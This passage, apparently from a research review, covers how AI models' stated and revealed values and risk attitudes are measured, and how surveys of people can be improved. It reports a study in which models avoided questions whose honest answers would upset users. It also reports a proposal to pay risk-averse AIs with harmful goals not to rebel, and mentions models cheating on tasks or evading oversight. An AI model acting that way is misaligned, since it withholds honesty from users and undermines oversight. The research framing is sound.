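Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the forced choice matters. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, models compared the values in the abstract, two at a time. For what the researchers call the revealed ranking, models chose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if unrelated.

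| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher for most models (from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the abstract comparisons allowed "equal preference" or "depends", models gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time, so the forced choice had hidden much indecision. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. The second row therefore reflects only the firmer preferences, which predicted the choices in the dilemmas fairly well. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know a model's strongest priorities, but it is little evidence about the comparisons that were left out.

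The third row is harder to interpret. If a model gives neutral answers to 99% of the dilemmas, only about 30 remain for ranking 16 values. A correlation near zero may then reflect too little data, so it is weak evidence that the model's choices contradict its stated values.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely improved the match, and it consistently worsened it for Claude models. A developer can't assume that a model will follow a list of priorities just because the list came from its own answers.

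An earlier study described a model's choice in an imaginary trolley problem as a revealed preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that choosing an action in a written dilemma is still answering a vignette.

### Making models do the task they choose

Wang and colleagues instead gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to begin whichever task they chose.

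| What the models chose between | Example | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter and a longer version of one task | Converting 20 or 40 temperatures, or writing 20 or 40 crossword clues | Most chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones |
| Two questions to answer | Explaining a concept or recommending a product | They favoured explanations and avoided recommendations and ethical judgments |
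| Two work assignments | A job from a technical firm or one from real estate | They favoured professional and technical work and avoided real estate |

The aversion to tedious work was stronger in more capable models. Length alone doesn't explain the aversion, because the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that needed similar amounts of text. Models also strongly favoured "leisure questions". The researchers created these by letting models write about anything they liked, then working backwards to questions that would produce similar text.

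The most important result for value learning is that models avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably upset the person asking. The estimated effect is 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If two questions differed only in this respect, a model would choose the uncomfortable one about 14% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14. A vignette about whether honesty matters more than comfort could easily fail to reveal this, because the avoidance appears only when the model has something else to do, as an agent working through a list of jobs often does.

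The experiment doesn't show how often models' statements and actions differ, because it had no condition in which models only said which task they would prefer. It is also uncertain whether extra work matters to a model in the way that losing money matters to a person. The models did have reason to expect the work, because the researchers didn't warn them that the assignments would be cut off after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs).

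Forced choices caused problems here too, because some models often picked an option based on its position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the link between capability and consistency weakened for questions and was too small to detect for work assignments.

In a separate test, models had free time. When they could only write, their essays were very similar, and another model classified 84% of the 400 essays as contemplative. When they had a computer and web access, they chose different activities. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models that produce similar text may therefore behave quite differently once they can act.

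### Training on gambles

Some researchers want to make AI models risk-averse as a safety measure. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that a risk-averse AI with harmful goals would prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion, so people could often pay it to cooperate. The proposal depends on risk aversion generalizing to larger gambles, because developers can only afford to train on small ones.

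The usual target is the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. Under this function, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $38. Utility stays below zero however large the prize, so a 10% chance of any sum is worth at most −100 × ln(0.9), or $10.54. An AI with this utility function would therefore choose a sure $11 over a 10% chance of any amount of money.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. Before training, it chose the cautious option about 2% of the time. This rose to about 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity directly. The risk aversion carried over surprisingly far, but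 even the most effective method failed about 30% of the time, which makes it a weak safeguard.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scored properly cautious reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. Recognising the right reasoning is easier than producing the right choice, so a developer shouldn't take this result as evidence that a model will choose correctly.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion carries over to a different question format. They compared models trained on gambles with models trained on a description of a character. The description included the utility function above and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". Character training made a student model's answers to open-ended questions more like those of a teacher, a copy of the same model with the description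 in its instructions. The main test used menus of options with numerical probabilities, which these open-ended questions left out.

The new formats placed the decision inside a larger piece of work, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", let the model divide a budget freely, or required it to act through a software tool. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on gambles. These figures make character training look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the best of twelve descriptions. On two Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well as character training or better.

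In the budget test, models trained on cautious choices between gambles often answered in the format of their training examples and put the entire budget into the risky option, which is the kind of failure a developer should worry about. After character training, one Gemma model became too cautious on every gamble near the point of indifference, and all four models expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

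The software-tool test comes closest to an agent's work, but the model still faced a gamble that was described to it, over imaginary resources. Neither team gave its trained models a long task in which they had to discover the risks themselves. There is little evidence about how models would act in such a task, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict whether a model will cheat on a task or evade oversight.

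Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tests of risk attitude, 100 times each. Individual models were fairly consistent across the tests, whereas people's results on different tasks barely correlate. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) similarly reports that five of six models kept nearly the same rank for boldness across three tasks.

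Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models to be more harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2–8%, even though the training wasn't about gambling. When forecasting companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors, heavily trained models also predicted too little. Their forecasts therefore moved in the same direction as their answers to risk questions. But a forecast is a judgment about what someone else will do, so this doesn't show that the models would have invested less themselves.

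### Stated odds and lists of past outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they are told them, and an AI agent may have to work out a risk from past results. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. Some questions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past outcomes.

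The leading reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, and their choices changed only moderately when they saw a list. Conversational models' choices changed much more, shifting away from the higher average payoff. Smaller open models' choices also often changed a lot, even when the models had reasoning training. People, unlike the models, chose the higher average payoff more consistently when they saw lists.

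The analogy with people partly holds. A model can choose differently on the same gamble depending on whether the odds are stated, and a short list of outcomes can misrepresent the odds to a model just as a small sample can to a person. In an example from Ge and colleagues, a gamble with a 70% chance of winning appears as a list with 15 wins in 20, or 75%. Many models came closer to maximizing average payoff when the list had 100 outcomes than when it had 20, as one would expect from sampling error.

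Other explanations for people's choices don't apply to the models, which did not decide when to stop sampling and never won or lost anything along the way. The whole list also stayed in front of them, so they could not forget the early draws. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Horowitz and Plonsky that did use repeated choices. According to its title, the models showed human biases but "distinct learning patterns".

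It is also unclear whether models, like people, give rare outcomes less weight when outcomes are listed than when the odds are stated. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which a γ of 1 means no distortion and a lower γ means extra weight on small chances. For people, γ rose from 0.79 with stated odds to 0.92 with lists, the usual human pattern. It also rose for all three leading reasoning models but fell for three of the four leading conversational ones. These estimates are fragile because they rest on three pairs of gambles, and because fitting another version of the theory produced a γ of 0.13 for people with stated odds.

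The size of the gap matters more to a developer than its cause. An agent deciding whether to restart a server is more likely to have a log of earlier restarts than a stated 5% chance of failure. If the agent runs on a conversational model, its answer to a vignette that states the 5% chance may poorly predict what it will do with the log.

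## Which ways of asking give more usable answers?

Correcting people's answers afterwards requires deciding which answers are mistakes. A developer can avoid some of those decisions by asking in a better way. Economists, health researchers and computer scientists have tested several remedies, but each addresses only some of the weaknesses of vignettes.

### Letting people draw from the odds

Simulated experience can reduce the gap between how people respond to described risks and to experienced ones. People watch a computer draw outcomes from a known distribution before they choose. They lose nothing on these draws and can see hundreds in a few minutes.

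*The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared four ways of explaining a risky fund to investors: numbers, random draws, a graph, and a "risk tool" that combined them. Participants then divided money between this fund and a risk-free one. Those who had seen draws, alone or in the risk tool, put more into the risky fund. People who invested more in it also tended to estimate a lower chance of loss.

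More risk-taking is an improvement only if people had been exaggerating the danger. Other experiments suggest that simulation helps people understand the odds. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) found that people answered probability questions more accurately after simulated experience than after reading a description. *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015) found that simulated experience improved people's understanding of financial products and led them to reconsider their choices.

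A short run of random draws can also mislead, because it may miss a rare outcome. The developer can prevent this by using a fixed deck, such as 40 trips of which exactly four go wrong, and keeping the results on screen. Even then, the cards can't convey what a missed connection is like.

### Warnings, certainty and consequences

Economists have developed other techniques for reducing hypothetical bias, mainly for surveys about what people would pay. The simplest is to tell people, before they answer, that respondents usually say they would pay more than they really do. Cummings and Taylor (1999), in *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, read people a script with this warning before hypothetical votes on donating to environmental and other causes. The script brought the results close to those of votes with real money. But in List's (2001) sports card auctions, a script removed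 the overstatement only among ordinary buyers, not among experienced dealers.

A script also pushes people's answers in one direction, so it could lower the stated price of someone who had not exaggerated. With large gambles, people tend to become more cautious when the money is real, so the script would have to warn them against understating their caution instead. There is much less evidence on whether that warning would work.

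Another technique is to ask people how sure they are and count only the confident answers. Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997) asked people whether they would donate towards removing old roads near the Grand Canyon. Hypothetical donations matched real ones when the researchers counted only people who were very certain. Blumenschein and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay Without Bias*, offered patients a diabetes management service. Counting only those who were "definitely sure" removed the gap between hypothetical and real choices, but a warning script did not.

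The right cut-off for certainty varies between studies, and researchers can find it only by comparing answers with real payments. It is also unclear how to apply the method to choices between gambles. Researchers can treat an uncertain yes to a donation request as a no, but neither gamble is the obvious default. An AI agent could instead act on the confident answers and ask again about the others.

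Developers can also give the answers real consequences. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, surveyed people in Quebec about tree planting. People who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy stated values that matched those from choices with real payments. A travel assistant, for example, can truthfully tell its user that it will book future trips according to their answers.

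People's answers may mean something different when they believe they are training an AI. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who believed they were training a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it norms they wanted it to follow. Such answers are useful to a developer who wants to know how an AI should behave, but misleading to one who wants to predict what the person would do.

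### What medical regulators recommend

Medical regulators already use hypothetical choices to inform real decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered a survey of patients' preferences when it assessed a device for treating obesity, according to FDA economist David Gebben's talk *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*. FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* describes how another survey informed the agency's decision to widen the approved uses of a home dialysis machine.

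In March 2026, the FDA replaced its 2016 advice on patient preference surveys for medical devices with nonbinding final guidance. The 2024 draft, as summarised by the consultancy RegDesk, recommended giving both the chance of harm and the chance of no harm, for instance 20% and 80%. The final version made only minor changes to the draft, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices*.

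A separate draft, FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, covers drugs. Regulators and drug companies wrote it together through an international council, and Pignatti, in *ICH E22 guideline general considerations patient preference studies*, gives December 2026 as the expected date of adoption. Much of its advice would suit an AI developer:

- Present probabilities with suitable numbers, words and graphics, and check that people understand them.
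- Reduce the effects of framing, of reference values and of the order of the questions.
- Test a draft of the survey on a few people who think aloud as they answer.
- Include a choice in which one option is plainly worse, to detect careless answers.
- If some answers are removed, also report the results with those answers included.

The draft also advises against extrapolating beyond the range of values in the survey. An agent following this advice wouldn't use ten answers about prizes under $4 to settle a $400,000 lawsuit. The draft adds that most quality checks can't by themselves identify which answers to remove. A developer should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to look more closely at someone's answers.

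The draft excludes revealed preferences from its scope and doesn't discuss warning scripts or questions about certainty. A patient could understand every question, answer consistently and still choose a different treatment when ill. Following the guidance would make a survey clearer, but only later choices can show whether people's answers predict what they do.

### Teaching raters the learner's rule

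Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer so that their answers fit the learning algorithm. An algorithm that learns from comparisons has to assume a rule for how people compare options. It might assume that they prefer the course of action that has earned more so far, or the one that shows better decisions. These rules can disagree about risk. The first favors buying a winning lottery ticket over buying a losing one, even though buying either may be a bad decision.

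The researchers tested both rules in a simple game. A van moves around a grid, losing points for fuel, gaining them for coins and earning 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the point values and then compared pairs of short paths. Apart from the control groups, some participants saw each path's score under one of the rules, some had practised following a rule, and some answered a reworded question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the first rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the second.

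The table shows how often people's answers matched the intended rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Change | People per group | Match with "more points so far" | Match with "better decisions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown on screen | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training in the same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
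| Reworded question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing the scores had a large effect, but the developer must already know how good each outcome is. Training also worked, except when people had to apply the harder rule in a new game, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. Rewording the question is much easier, but it reliably increased agreement with only one rule. In a version of the game with chance events, new wordings did not significantly increase agreement with the rules they were meant to encourage.

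The groups that received training or a reworded question were very small. The significance tests also treated each comparison as independent, although about 500 comparisons came from only ten people, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

Answers that fit the rule better usually led to better learned reward functions, but not always. Training people to count the points earned so far raised agreement with that rule from 54% to 76%, but the algorithm learned less well from their answers than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule, which can leave the underlying rewards ambiguous.

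### Better measurement or convenient answers?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. The best argument for this is that the learner and the rater need to agree on what an answer means. If one rater judges risky advice by how it turned out and another by how sensible it was, a clearer question makes their answers easier to interpret without telling them how much risk to accept.

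Training can go further and turn the question into one about arithmetic. People who learned the points rule practised with feedback on whether their choices were "correct", and then answered "which path has the highest score so far?" Asked how often they agreed with the rule, they gave an average answer of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average for the rule about better decisions was 6.3.

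Training also made people's answers more definite. The control group answered "can't tell" in 27 of 500 comparisons, but people trained on the points rule gave that answer in only three. This may mean they understood the task better, or only that they had a formula to apply.

Teaching a formula did little harm in the game because the researchers had decided what every outcome was worth. A developer who wants to learn people's attitudes to risk doesn't know the right answer in advance. If the developer trained raters to pick the option with the highest average payoff, their answers would be consistent and easy to predict, but would imply that r is zero for everyone. The developer can safely teach raters what a 10% chance means, but teaching them how much to mind it would change the attitudes the developer is trying to measure.

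### Repeats, reversed wordings and "no preference"

Repeating questions shows how noisy someone's answers are. From d, the share of repeats on which the answers differ, the developer can work out e, the chance that any one answer departs from the person's usual one:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If answers to a repeated question differ 32% of the time, the error rate e is 20%. Taking the majority of three answers would reduce it to about 10%, but for a close decision with an e of 40%, it would fall only to 35%. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so the developer should leave some days between repeats and shuffle the details.

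Repeating the same wording can't reveal a framing effect, because a person swayed by the wording may give the same answer every time. The developer should reverse the wording in some repeats. If the answer changes with the wording, the developer can record a range instead of a precise number.

A "no preference" option prevents forced choices from creating preferences that people don't have. The usual training method can handle such answers. For a tie between A and B, the quantity it minimises is

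−½ ln P(A over B) − ½ ln P(B over A)

which is lowest when both probabilities are 50%, so the model learns to give the options equal scores. "Can't tell" needs a separate button, because someone who can't compare two options hasn't said that they are equally good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left those answers out of their data.

But people may use these buttons to avoid the close decisions that a developer most needs to learn from. The developer could then ask which option the person would choose if they had to, and store that answer separately as a weaker preference.

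### Asking about policies

When an agent will make a decision many times, the developer can ask people about a policy instead of single cases. They need to see the combined odds, which few people can work out in their heads. *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1999) found that people were more willing to accept a series of gambles when they saw the distribution of the final total.

### An illustration: booking flights with tight connections

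The following illustrative protocol combines these remedies, but nobody has tested it as a whole. A travel assistant has to choose between two itineraries with the same departure and arrival times. The cheaper one has a connection that fails 10% of the time, making the traveller five hours late. The other almost never fails.

The assistant first tells the user that it will book real trips according to their answers, which they can change at any time. It then shows a deck of 40 trips, four of them with missed connections, and leaves the results on screen.

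| When | What the assistant asks | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Would you pay $10, $20, $40 or $80 more for the safer connection? (Four separate questions in random order) | "You miss it 10 times in 100 and make it 90 times" |
| One week later | The same four questions in a new order | "You make it 90 times in 100 and miss it 10 times" |
| The same day | For 20 such trips a year, should I always pay up to $20 more? | Total cost and odds for the year |
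| One month later | The prices at which the answers changed | Both wordings, on different days |

Users can answer "no preference" or "can't tell" to every question. Half of them see the two wordings in the opposite order, so the developer can separate the effect of wording from that of time. One extra question offers the safer connection at a lower price. If someone turns that connection down, the assistant asks why, since they may have misread the question or may dislike the airport.

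Suppose a user agrees to pay up to $40 in the first session but only $20 in the second, and answers "can't tell" about $40 a month later. The assistant would pay up to $20 without asking, book the tight connection if the price difference is $80 or more, and ask about anything in between.

The question about the whole year checks this rule. Paying $20 each time would cost $400. Taking the tight connection every time would mean two missed connections on average, with a 12% chance of none and a 13% chance of four or more. If the user would pay $20 for one trip but not $400 for the year, the assistant should show them both answers and ask which it should follow.

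The rule applies only to ordinary trips with similar odds. The assistant should ask again before a trip to a wedding, or when the chance of missing the connection is 2%. It should not use the user's answers about trips to manage their savings.

To test the answers, the developer needs later bookings that the assistant has not influenced. For a random fifth of trips, the assistant could show both itineraries, with their prices and odds, before recommending either. The developer would count only trips that users paid for themselves and whose two prices differed by $10 to $80. Bookings made soon after a missed connection need separate analysis, because the user may be reacting to bad luck.

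Ten such bookings are too few to judge the protocol for one person, because if it predicts 80% of choices correctly, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. With five bookings from each of 400 users, the standard error would be about one point, or somewhat more because each person's choices tend to be alike. The developer should compare the protocol's accuracy with that of a simple alternative, such as assuming every user has the average user's limit. If the individual answers predict no better, the assistant should stop asking these questions and let users choose between the two itineraries.
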